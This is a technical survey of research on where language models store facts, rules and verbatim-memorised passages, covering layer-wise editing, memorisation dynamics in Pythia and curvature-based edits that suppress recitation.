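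The four other models were given the numbers of examples chosen for Llama, which didn't always suit them. Gemma, for instance, learned only 51% of the causal rules at full depth with 10 examples per item, but 93% with 24. This may have made some comparisons less clear. Across all runs, the choice of model accounted for 34% of the variation in the profiles, and the kind of learning for 25%. Anyone who has found a good layer for editing one model should probably test it again before using it in another.

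### Writing facts into three bands of one model

A second experiment with adapters had a similar result for facts, but also showed side effects. In *LSTMem*, a paper on memory systems for language models, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited the 24-layer model Qwen3.5-2B using rank-8 LoRA in one of three bands of layers. Each band had the same number of trainable weights. They taught the model 19,086 facts one at a time, in groups of up to 512, and restored the original model before each new group. After each fact, they tested the model on the edited question, a rewording of it and an unrelated fact.

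| Layers trained | Edited question | Reworded question | Unrelated fact kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 56.9% | 51.6% | 94.4% |
| 9–16 | 63.2% | 60.1% | 92.7% |
| 17–24 | 64.8% | 63.6% | 74.6% |

Recall improved with depth, as in Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiment, though much less steeply. But the late band did far more damage to unrelated facts, even though the training included a penalty meant to protect the same facts the test asked about. The middle band gave most of the benefit with little of the damage. Editing only the high layers of LLaMA-7B also disturbed similar subjects more than editing only the low layers did. Both results give reason to doubt that late edits are safer.

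Ramnauth and Scassellati found late adapters the most bounded for facts, which seems to contradict this, but the two tests measure different things. Boundedness includes rejecting false versions of the new fact, such as another capital for Norvessa, while Shi, Yang and colleagues asked about unrelated subjects. An edit can be precise about its own subject and still disturb others. For someone removing private information, errors about other subjects are probably harder to notice, because there are so many facts to check.

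### One rule at two depths

Rules add another complication because a model can know each one in several forms. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, collected 200 rules from mathematics and physics and wrote each as a formula, a description and a worked instance. To test editing, they changed the rules, for example by redefining the geometric mean of $a$ and $b$ from $\sqrt{ab}$ to $\sqrt{a+b}$. The edited model should then describe it as the square root of the sum and give 5 for 16 and 9, instead of the correct 12.

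Causal tracing pointed to different layers for different forms of a rule. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, restoring activations had the most effect at layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions, and at layers 13 to 15 for instances. Two Qwen models (at about layers 3 to 5 and 12 to 14) and LLaMA-3-8B (at layers 7 to 9 and 15 to 16) showed the same split. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts for each form, but these were the same 200 repeated five times, so the repeats added no new rules.

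The later peak roughly matches the layers that Nepal and colleagues found critical for maths in the Llama models, where the critical layers were 15 and 18. It doesn't match in Qwen-2.5-7B, where tracing peaked at layers 12 to 14 and the critical layer was 23. Tracing followed the rule's name through the network, while removing a layer affected every token, so the two methods may have found different steps of the same calculation.

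Wang and colleagues then built an editor on MEMIT that makes one change in early layers for the formula and description, and another in middle layers for the instance. In Qwen2-7B, it scored 87.6% on a test of whether the new rule held across all three forms, compared with 19.6% for ordinary MEMIT. A version that edited all three forms in MEMIT's usual layers scored 82.5%, so most of the gain did not come from the choice of layers.

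The choice of layers mattered more when the model had to apply the rule to numbers. Moving the instance edits to the middle layers and the other edits to the early layers raised the score on this task from 50.6% to 63.9% in Qwen2-7B, and from 35.5% to 40.4% in LLaMA-3-8B. Here tracing seems to have led to a better edit, despite the evidence that it can't predict the best layer for a single fact. A stricter test would swap the two ranges and put the instances early. For removal, the result suggests that a model may still be able to apply a rule after its formula is deleted, and that testing only for the formula would miss this.

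### What the best place to write reveals

These training experiments show which layers can learn a new item while the rest of the network stays fixed, but they don't directly show where pretraining stored anything. Pretraining adjusts every layer at once, so a fact that is hard to add by training the early layers alone could still normally be stored partly in those layers.

In the LSTMem experiment, adapters changed only the attention parts of the model. The MLP layers, which most editing research treats as the store of facts, kept their weights, yet the model still learned well over half the new facts. This result does not show that pretraining stores facts in attention, or in whichever band scored highest.

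A better test would train the whole network and then replace or remove the resulting weight changes layer by layer. Weight grafting does nearly this. Its results for recall at the final token in Llama 3 and Gemma give some support to the advantage of late layers for facts, although those facts also came from fine-tuning. There seems to be no equivalent test for words, causal rules or procedures.

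Adapters are also a poor guide to removal, since subtracting $BA$ restores the original weights and the old answers with them.

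## Passages memorised word for word

Pretraining can change every layer of a model, whereas an experimenter who teaches a model through adapters chooses which layers can change. A passage memorised in pretraining is easy to recognise because the model recites it. Several studies place this memorisation mainly in the lower layers, the opposite of what the depth hypothesis predicts. Yet switching off attention in the highest layers also stops the recitation, and does less harm to the model than switching it off in any other layers. The two findings conflict only if recitation has to be blocked in the layers where the model learned the passage.

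### Counting what a model can recite

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the first 32 tokens of a passage from its training data and having it continue with the most probable token at each step. If the next 32 tokens match the original exactly, the passage counts as memorised, or *32-extractable*. The test requires access to the training data, so much of this research uses Pythia, a family of open models whose developers also released the training text (the Pile, a public collection of prose and code) and copies of each model saved throughout training.

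Requiring an exact match is strict, because a model that gets each token right 98% of the time would complete only about half of its 32-token passages (0.98³² ≈ 0.52). In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the passages previously listed as extractable, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software.

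The completion test can also count text that the model never memorised. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) identified 1,000 passages for which OLMo-2-1B, given 25 tokens, could produce the next 25. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained the model again. The retrained model still completed a significant share of the passages.

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sort extractable passages by how the model might produce them. *Recited* passages occur more than five times in the training data. *Reconstructed* passages follow a simple pattern, such as a repeated phrase or a list of rising numbers. The rest, which occur five times or fewer, are *recollected*. They based the cut-off on perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. Memorised and unmemorised passages differ most in perplexity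 at six copies, and there is almost no difference among passages with very many copies. Recited passages, many of them licences, liturgy or web-page boilerplate, are the majority in every Pythia model they studied. The recollected share grows with model size, from 4.5% in the model with 70 million weights to 11.3% in the one with 12 billion.

The models may have memorised less of the recalled text from so few copies than it appears. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, manually examined rare passages that Pythia-6.9B could complete. Over half were templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt, and others were number sequences or slight variants of common texts. They also trained models on new passages exactly once. Even with small training batches, which give each passage more influence, the 6.9-billion-weight model could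 then reproduce only about 12 tokens in a row.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, reached a similar view by training small image classifiers on maps of Pythia's attention. The classifiers often confused recollected passages with the other kinds. They did much better when the passages were instead divided into those Pythia could largely guess from the prompt, those it had to recall, and those it had not memorised.

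### Early evidence for the lower layers

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, searched GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer model, for the weights involved in reciting memorised passages. They found 442 passages for which the model, given 50 tokens, recited the next 50. They then computed the gradient of the loss on the second 50 tokens, both for these passages and for passages the model had not memorised. Memorised passages had smaller gradients overall, as expected for text the model already predicts well. Their gradients were concentrated in the lower layers, while the gradients for the other passages were concentrated in the higher layers.

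Attention head 2 in layer 1 (counting from 0) stood out. It attends mostly to rare words, and Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words as a signature for looking up the rest. Replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of one prompt, stopped the model from reciting 45 of the 50 tokens it had recited before.

They also fine-tuned only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, to make the memorised passages less likely while leaving other text alone. This worked at least as well as changing every weight, while changing a random 0.1% had little effect. The chosen weights clearly influence the recitation, but as with editing facts, that doesn't show they store the passages. The choice of passages may matter too, because Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the passages were code, where strict syntax makes much of the continuation easy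 to guess.

Huang and colleagues used a cleaner comparison. They continued training a Pythia checkpoint twice on almost the same data, but inserted new passages repeatedly in only one of the runs. The control model, which had never seen the passages, still predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly, so general language ability was enough for those. For the remaining tokens, they copied activations from the model that had memorised the passages into the control model, one layer at a time. The question was how much of a layer's contribution depended on weights that memorisation had changed. They computed

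$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}}$$

where each $p$ is how often the control model then produced the next memorised token. For $p_{\text{out}}$ they copied the layer's output, for $p_{\text{in}}$ only its input, and for $p_{\text{none}}$ neither. Suppose these are 60%, 40% and 10%. Then $R$ is 0.6, which means that the control model's own layer, given the right input, can do 60% of the work.

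In the 12-layer Pythia-160M, $R$ was above 50% for most layers. It fell to around 30% in the MLP parts of layers 1 and 3 and the attention parts of layers 1 and 4. These parts probably hold more of the memorised text than the others, so this experiment also points to the lower layers, but even there the model was partly using its general language ability. The results cover only the next token or two, because copying one layer almost never produced four memorised tokens in a row. Huang and colleagues conclude that verbatim memorisation is so entangled with general ability that it will be very hard to isolate.

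### Switching off attention near the output

The best evidence for the depth hypothesis in this area comes from Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*. They bypassed attention in one layer at a time in six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion weights. In the bypassed layer, each token attends only to itself, so no information moves between positions, but the MLP works as usual.

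When Menta and colleagues bypassed a single layer in the last quarter of the 24-layer GPT-Neo 1.3B, recitation often fell sharply and scores on five general benchmarks hardly changed. Bypassing an early layer left the model unable to write coherent text. Bypassing a single late layer had a weaker effect in larger models, but bypassing a quarter of the layers at once cut exact recitation to nearly zero in every model. The researchers conclude that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorisation, and that the earlier layers support general competence.

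The experiment with whole quarters undermines the first half of that conclusion. Bypassing any one quarter cut recitation to nearly zero, so recitation needs attention at every depth. Bypassing the last quarter did the least harm to the model's other abilities. That makes it useful for stopping recitation, but it doesn't show that the passages are stored in those layers.

The tests also make recitation look more fragile than other abilities, much as long answers made maths look more fragile than trivia. One wrong token spoils an exact recitation, while four of the five benchmarks ask the model only to choose between given answers or produce a single word. The fifth measures how well the model predicts ordinary text. Bypassing late layers raised the model's perplexity on that text only slightly, so the damage to general ability was small, but it may still be enough to break a long recitation.

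### How training writes a passage and wears it away

Eichin and colleagues studied memorisation as it happened, in Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each model they chose 32 recited passages, 32 recollected ones and two control groups of the same size. The control passages had similar numbers of copies in the training data, but the finished model could not reproduce them. The researchers left out code and repetitive text, which makes simple guessing a less likely explanation for the results.

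Each training step changes the loss on a passage a little. They split that change into contributions from the passage's own copies, from the rest of the training data, and from weight decay, a routine that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A contribution has three factors:

$$\Delta\text{loss}=-\,\lVert\Phi\rVert\;\lVert u\rVert\;\cos(\Phi,u)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged along the step. The vector $u$ is the part of the weight update that comes from one source, with its sign set so that positive alignment lowers the loss. The first factor is *sensitivity*, or how strongly the passage's loss responds to changes in the weights. The second is the size of the update, and the third is *alignment*, or how closely the update points in the direction that lowers the passage's loss.

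Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passage has a sensitivity of 2, and one of its copies produces an update of size 0.1 with an alignment of 0.35. The loss on the passage falls by 0.07. If the rest of the data produces an update of size 1 at every step, with an alignment of −0.0005, the loss on the passage rises by 0.001 per step. After 70 steps without another copy, it is back to where it started.

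A passage is only partly aligned with its own update, because Pythia's optimiser divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. For example, a gradient of (10, 1) becomes a step of (10, 10) if the typical sizes are 1 and 0.1, and the alignment drops to 0.77. In Pythia-1B, alignment with a passage's own update was around 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for the controls. The same exposure therefore moves the model more efficiently towards reciting some passages than others.

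Training on other data also weakened the model's memory of recited passages the most. This effect began around step 256 and grew as training went on, and weight decay added to it. For recollected passages and controls, the effect of other data stayed near zero. This would explain why recited passages need so many copies, since the model keeps forgetting and relearning them. The effect was weaker in larger models, which fits earlier findings that larger models forget less.

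Memorised passages were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, where alignment with their own updates was also highest. The degradation of recited passages was concentrated in layers 0 to 3 of the 16 layers in Pythia-1B. Within the layers, the MLP parts contributed most to alignment, about twice as much as in the control groups. Contributions came from throughout the network but peaked in the lower layers.

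These updates are simulated. The Pythia releases don't include the optimiser's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues estimated part of it and left out momentum, the part of each step that carries over from earlier steps. They also inserted the passages into a batch at each saved checkpoint, because finding every real occurrence would have been impractical. Both choices could bias the results.

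### Memorisation while the model learns grammar

By step 10,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1B correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the passages it would eventually memorise. It took longer to recite whole passages, because a single wrong token fails the test. Its scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, first levelled off at about the same time. (Eichin and colleagues put the plateau at around step 10,000 in their results and around step 5,000 in their discussion.) So the model was learning to predict these passages while it was still learning basic grammar. The image classifiers, by contrast, mostly fitted wrong labels after they had learned the general patterns. The result also differs from theories of human memory that assign learning specifics and learning general patterns to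 separate fast and slow systems.

The 80% figure overstates how much the model had memorised by then, because the model also predicted slightly more than half as many tokens correctly in the control passages. The timing is even harder to interpret for recollected passages. Their loss was already lower than that of the controls by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, when a passage with at most five copies would very probably not have come up yet. The model must have found these passages easier for some other reason, such as near-copies elsewhere in the data or predictable wording. That would also explain why the model doesn't forget them later in training, and it fits the doubts Huang and colleagues raised about recollection.

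Models continue to memorise passages late in training. Prashanth and colleagues found that the number of extractable passages in the 12-billion-weight Pythia kept growing throughout training, though more slowly than the amount of text it had been trained on. When Huang and colleagues inserted the same new passages at different stages of training, later checkpoints memorised longer stretches of them. A model that is better at language has less to learn about each new passage. Eichin and colleagues think that most of the machinery for memorising forms early and that later training mainly refines and maintains it. That could well be right, but much of the memorised text comes later in training.

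### Deleting a few thousand weights

Eichin and colleagues ranked the model's weights by how much each had helped to lower the loss on the 64 memorised passages, then set the highest-ranking ones to zero to test whether they were responsible for the recitation. They left out the input embeddings, the table of starting vectors for tokens, because deleting weights there damaged the model's handling of ordinary text as fast as it stopped the recitation.

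With influences measured only up to step 2,000, zeroing 0.02% of the remaining weights in the finished Pythia-1B brought the number of extractable passages close to zero. With influences from later in training, zeroing 0.002%, or fewer than 20,000 of the model's billion weights, was enough. The smaller deletions raised the loss on control passages by less than 0.1, so the model typically gave the right token up to 10% less probability than before. Results were similar for models of up to 2.8 billion weights.

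In Pythia-1B, deleting one attention head, head 0 in layer 0, left only 6 of the 64 passages extractable. The deletion also raised the control loss by about 0.25, a considerable increase for a general-purpose model. In models with 1.4 billion or more weights, no single head tested had this effect.

Remarkably few weights need to be deleted, but this is not yet a targeted edit. The deletion stopped recitation of all the memorised passages together, and the experiment does not show whether it could remove one and leave the rest intact. The experiment used the same 64 passages to choose the weights and to test the result. A passage counted as removed if the model no longer reproduced 32 tokens exactly, even if only a few words were wrong. Eichin and colleagues say that the effects on robustness and on other predictions remain unclear.

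Most of the deleted weights were in attention, although the MLP layers had contributed most to the alignment of memorised passages. The deletion may have cut the model's access to the passages while leaving much of the stored text in place.

### Learned low, blocked high

When a model recites a passage, the lower layers may recognise the prompt and add information about the continuation to the residual stream, but later layers still have to turn that information into the right next token. Blocking any necessary step stops the recitation, but blocking a late one does less harm to other tasks because fewer layers depend on it. On this account, Eichin and colleagues found where most of the learning happens, and Menta and colleagues found a late step that other tasks mostly don't need.

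Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, propose much the same two stages after studying 20 models from six families. They applied each model's output matrix to the residual stream at every layer. The probability of the correct token rose slowly at first and then jumped in the late layers. This happened for both memorised and unmemorised text, so the jump seems to be a general feature of producing output. When they disabled attention heads in Pythia-12B and OLMo2-13B, the heads that mattered for nearly every type of memorised text were mostly in the early-to-middle layers. OLMo2 also had a fair number in higher layers, so the division between the stages probably varies with the model.

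Dentan and colleagues explain the conflict differently: they think the studies that point to lower layers mostly measured guessing. In the 36-layer Pythia-12B, the attention patterns that marked a passage as guessable were strongest around layer 6, and those that marked it as recalled were strongest in the last layer. Their explanation may hold for GPT-Neo and its code, but it is less convincing for the study by Eichin and colleagues, who excluded code and repetition and still found the peak in the lower layers. The classifiers also show only which attention patterns differ between kinds of passage, and a pattern in the last layer could belong to the final step of a recall that began much lower down.

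In a third study, *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for the connections in GPT-Neo 125M that determine whether the model starts to recite a memorised passage. Disrupting 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, cut the share of cases in which the model continued with the memorised token from 97% to 12%. This worked well only when they replaced the connections' signals with ones from carefully matched prompts, but poorly when they set the signals to zero. They suggest that recitation depends on a small trigger that is easy to disrupt and a more spread-out store that is hard to change, and that safeguards might do better to target the trigger.

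That is reasonable advice for a company that only offers its model through a website. It helps less once the weights are public, because bypassing attention in the top layers changes no weights, and anyone can switch the attention back on. Even without access to the weights, a different prompt may be enough to recover a passage. Huang and colleagues tested the sparse fine-tuning of Stoehr and colleagues and two other unlearning methods with about 1,000 prompt variants per passage, made by shifting the prompt along the passage or replacing single words. After sparse fine-tuning, the original prompt still recovered 23 of the 50 tokens on average, and the most successful variant recovered 36. Under this method and another that trains directly against the passage, the share of passages recovered in full rose from 22% to 56%. Taking the best of 1,000 attempts is bound to raise the score, but someone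 trying to recover the text would do the same. The third method, which deletes neurons, resisted the altered prompts better, though the model often repeated itself.

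## Separating memorised from shared computation by loss curvature

Different interventions at different depths stop a model from reciting passages, so depth may be the wrong way to divide up a network. One weight matrix contains millions of numbers, and a layer could use some combinations of them for almost every input and others for a single passage. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried to separate these two kinds of combination within each matrix. Their edit stopped most recitation in a language model, including of passages that nobody had listed for deletion, but the model also lost much of its arithmetic ability and many of its rarer facts.

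### Why one memory is sharp but memories on average are flat

A direction in weight space is a fixed recipe for changing many weights together, such as raising one by 0.3 while lowering another by 0.1. If training has brought the loss close to a minimum, moving the weights a small distance $\delta$ along a direction raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac12\,c\,\delta^2$$

where $c$ is the loss curvature in that direction. The same small move does 50 times as much harm at a curvature of 50 as at a curvature of 1.

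Earlier work found that the loss on a single memorised example tends to be sharply curved. A network that recites a phone number relies on precise values of some weights, so a slight change can spoil the number, whereas general rules tend to survive small changes. Merullo and colleagues found memorised material in the flattest directions instead, because they averaged the curvature over a large body of text.

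Suppose 100 examples all use one shared direction, each with a curvature of 1, so its average curvature is 1. Only one example uses a second, private direction. That example has a curvature of 50 there and the other 99 have a curvature of 0, so the average is 0.5. Moving the weights by 0.1 along the private direction raises the loss on that one example by 0.25, while the same move along the shared direction raises the loss on every example by only 0.005. But averaged over all 100 examples, the private move raises the loss by 0.0025, half as much as the shared one. With 10,000 examples, the private direction's average curvature would drop to 0.005, while the shared direction's would still be 1.

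Loss curvature can separate memorised from shared computation only if different memorised items use mostly different directions in weight space. If many items shared a direction, their curvatures would add up and the direction would no longer look flat. The average curvature also doesn't show what a rarely used direction is for, so a direction used to recall a phone number could look exactly like one used for an unusual step in a calculation.

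### Sorting a weight matrix by curvature

To measure curvature, Merullo and colleagues used the Fisher information, a standard substitute for the curvature of the loss. For a direction $w$ of length 1 it is

$$c(w)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(w\cdot\nabla\log p(\hat y\mid x)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $x$ is a piece of text and $\hat y$ is a next token drawn at random from the model's own predictions. The value is high if moving along $w$ changes the predictions for many texts. The calculation needs ordinary text but no labels to mark which parts the model has memorised.

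The full calculation is far too big for a language model. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, and a table of the curvature for every pair of them would have about 280 trillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a method from 2015 for speeding up training, replaces the table with two much smaller matrices:

$$F\approx G\otimes A,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]$$

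Here $a$ is the vector of activations entering the weight matrix, $g$ is the gradient at its output, and $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of $G$ by the whole of $A$. Together, $A$ and $G$ have about 34 million entries. As *AI Engram* (2026) explains, K-FAC gets this saving by assuming that layers don't interact and that $a$ and $g$ are independent within a layer.

*Moir* (2026) points out that the matrix MEMIT uses to protect old keys during fact editing is an estimate of $A$. MEMIT therefore accounts for which inputs are common but not for $G$, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to the layer's output.

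K-FAC gives a natural way to split up a weight matrix $W$. Each eigenvector $v_j$ of $A$ is a pattern in the layer's input, and its eigenvalue $\mu_j$ measures how strongly that pattern occurs. Each eigenvector $u_i$ of $G$ is a pattern in the output, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how much it matters to the predictions. Every pair of patterns defines one direction in the matrix, with curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$, so that

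$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\top},\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j$$

Merullo and colleagues rank the pairs by curvature and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for a chosen share of the total curvature. They set $C_{ij}$ to zero for the rest.

An edit that keeps 60% of the total curvature can delete most of a matrix's components. Suppose a small matrix has output eigenvalues of 4 and 1 and input eigenvalues of 9 and 1. Multiplying each output eigenvalue by each input eigenvalue gives four components with curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. Keeping 60% of this total requires only the first component, so the edit deletes the other three. Keeping 90% requires the first two.

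This ranking ignores the size of $C_{ij}$. By the formula for a small move, deleting a component should raise the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda_i\mu_jC_{ij}^2$, so deleting a large component in a flat direction could raise the loss more than deleting a tiny one in a steep direction. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a project to reproduce the edit on a smaller model, proposes ranking by $\lambda_i\mu_jC_{ij}^2$ instead. The only results it lists so far are the original ones, as targets, and no other group seems to have published a rerun of the language-model edit.

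### Recitation in OLMo-2

Merullo and colleagues worked mainly with OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer model with public training data, and estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. Before editing the model, they checked whether memorised passages activated the flat directions more strongly than ordinary text did. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly, and ordinary text activated the most curved tenth 26% more strongly.

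They then edited the MLPs in layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the curvature in the two matrices that compute the neurons' activations (the keys, in key-value terms). They did not change the third matrix, which turns those activations into the layer's output (the values).

The main test gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised training passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. A second test used 512 famous quotations with the last eight tokens missing. The researchers compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that uses a list of passages to learn which individual weights to switch off. They also tried truncating the singular value decomposition, which drops the components that contribute least to a matrix and needs no curvature data.

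| Version of the model | Training passages recited | Quotations completed | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The edit changed far more than the word or two needed to break an exact match. On average, about 70% of a continuation would have needed correcting to restore the original passage. Given the start of Emily Dickinson's line "Heaven is what I cannot reach", the edited model continued with "go! The Earth is what I know!" It still completed the opening of the US Constitution correctly. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the prompts along the passages, as Huang and colleagues had done, the average exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. The model therefore retained more of the text than the original prompts revealed,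 though far less than remained after the sparse fine-tuning that Huang and colleagues tested.

The rise in perplexity is large enough to matter. It corresponds to a rise in loss of 0.18, which means that the edited model typically gave the correct next token about 17% less probability than before. When Eichin and colleagues deleted a few thousand weights from Pythia-1B, the loss on control passages rose by less than 0.1, although they used a different model and different text.

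The result for singular values weakens the case for using curvature, because in the 7B model the singular-value edit stopped recitation about as well as the curvature edit, with slightly lower perplexity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest singular values may happen to line up with the directions of high curvature, but they didn't test this directly. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in the 1B version of OLMo-2, where it left 28% of the quotations intact, compared with 40% for the singular-value edit. There is decent evidence that rarely used components support recitation, but weaker evidence that finding them requires measuring curvature.

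The method still needed some examples of memorised text. Merullo and colleagues tried many sets of up to three layers, retaining different shares of the curvature, and chose among them using half of their memorised training passages. Goodfire, the company where they did the work, acknowledges this in its explainer, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, and hopes that future versions won't need such examples. The researchers did not use the quotations to make the choice, so 16.1% is a fairer estimate than 3.4% of how much memorisation the edit leaves in other kinds of text.

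Layers 23 to 25 are in the last third of the network, but this doesn't necessarily support the depth hypothesis. They were chosen because editing them gave a good trade-off between reducing recitation and limiting other damage. As with bypassing attention in late layers, a good place to intervene may not be where the model stores the passages.

### From recitation to reasoning

Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited model on other tasks. The scores fell into a fairly smooth order.

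| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

TriviaQA gives the clearest comparison because it comes in two forms. The model's score fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when it had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. The edited model could evidently still find answers in a text but had lost access to some of the facts in its weights.

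The damage to mathematics was similarly narrow. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word, correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, and gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On harder exam questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score hardly changed. Longer solutions have more steps where an error can occur, but the model also got worse at simple sums with two-digit numbers, so length can't be the whole explanation.

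The ranges in the table cover only selected benchmarks. On a set of multistep arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, or 40% of the original score.

The apparent gains in logic also call for caution. The largest was in evaluating expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", where accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, or 12 more correct answers out of 250. In the example that Merullo and colleagues print as an improvement, both the original and edited models wrongly evaluate "False or not (True)" as true. The edited model still reaches the right answer because it keeps an "and" from the question that the original model changed to "or". I would take these results as evidence that the edit preserves logical ability, not that it improves it.

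Tasks that activated the flat directions more strongly before the edit generally lost more performance after it, which supports the idea that arithmetic and recall depend on those directions. The model may have memorised answers to arithmetic problems, much like a times table, or it may have a precise general method for addition that few texts require. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. If the model has a general method, the edit would be removing general competence because the model seldom uses it.

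BalancedSubnet suppresses recitation with less loss of facts, keeping 98% of the original score on TriviaQA and 90% on grade-school maths problems, compared with 83% and 66% for the curvature edit. But the model could still recite most of the famous quotations, and when a passage was blocked, it often just repeated the word "measure". The curvature edit reaches more memorised text because it removes rarely used directions in bulk, which also damages factual recall and arithmetic.

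### Why rare facts suffer most

The example with 100 texts also suggests that a fact should survive the edit if it comes up often enough. If only one text uses a direction, with a curvature of 50, the average is 0.5, and the edit would delete that direction before the shared one. If four texts use it, the average rises to 2, and the edit would delete the shared direction first.

Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of factual relation and found that the edit tended to reduce accuracy more on rarer ones. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, changed by a few points at most. On companies and their chief executives, among the rarest, it fell by 78% relative to the unedited model. The frequency ranking is approximate because it comes from an earlier model with different training data and relies on a property that correlates with frequency, not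 a direct count. Companies also change chief executives, so the training text may contain conflicting names, which could make these facts fragile regardless of how rare they are.

A private phone number is probably rare enough for the edit to remove, but so are many obscure facts that users may want. A famous copyrighted passage may be common enough to survive. After the edit, the 7B model still placed the Dursleys of *Harry Potter* in Privet Drive, though it added "London".

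However, curvature cannot replace counting how many copies of an item are in the training data. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied a type of image generator and measured how the loss curves as the input changes, rather than as the weights change. A gap between the curvature on training and validation data showed when a model began to memorise, but the curvature at an individual item did not reflect its number of copies.

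### Both ends of a vision transformer

Merullo and colleagues also trained a 12-layer vision transformer on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 10% of the labels randomised. Editing single layers worked best near the input and near the output. Editing the first and last MLPs together, keeping 75% of the curvature in each, worked better still.

Before the edit, the network gave 81.6% of the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels and 10.5% their true labels. After the edit, those figures were 3.5% and 66.5%. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The edited network classified the mislabelled pictures almost as well as new ones, roughly as one would hope if the memorised labels no longer had much influence. A network trained without the wrong labels reached 77.2% on new pictures, so the edit recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to them.

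The first layer mattered as well as the last, which is hard to reconcile with the depth hypothesis. The directions also tended to separate memorised from ordinary pictures more sharply in networks trained with stronger weight decay, with a marked jump around the standard setting for this architecture.

### Measuring curvature exactly

K-FAC is an approximation, so part of the effect could come from its assumptions. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, avoided this by computing the exact Fisher matrix for each layer of ResNet-20, a small image classifier. In one experiment they added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to CIFAR-10. Keeping only the 45 or so most curved directions in the first layer gave nearly full accuracy on real photographs and less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer,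 accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions. So the separation by curvature is real in at least some layers, but depth still matters.

The result also depended on the photographs used to measure the curvature. In a second experiment, 10% of the photographs had wrong labels. When Bernstein and colleagues measured curvature only on correctly labelled photographs, the most curved directions in a late convolutional layer favoured the correct labels. When they included the mislabelled photographs, much of this difference disappeared in that layer, and the pattern did not hold across the whole network. It could be difficult to assemble a sample free of memorised text for a language model, because nobody knows everything the model has memorised.

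Bernstein and colleagues also checked how many examples contribute to each direction. If $c_i$ is the curvature that example $i$ contributes and there are $n$ examples, the measure is

$$\Psi=\frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i c_i^2}$$

In the example with 100 texts, this is 1 for the shared direction and 0.01 for the private one. For the noise images, the results matched the theory well. Real photographs dominated the most curved directions, noise images contributed mainly to the flattest, and $\Psi$ fell about tenfold from the most curved directions to the flattest. But mislabelled photographs contributed in the same proportion as correctly labelled ones at every level of curvature, so the simple account of shared and private directions doesn't fully explain why the edit works on wrong labels.

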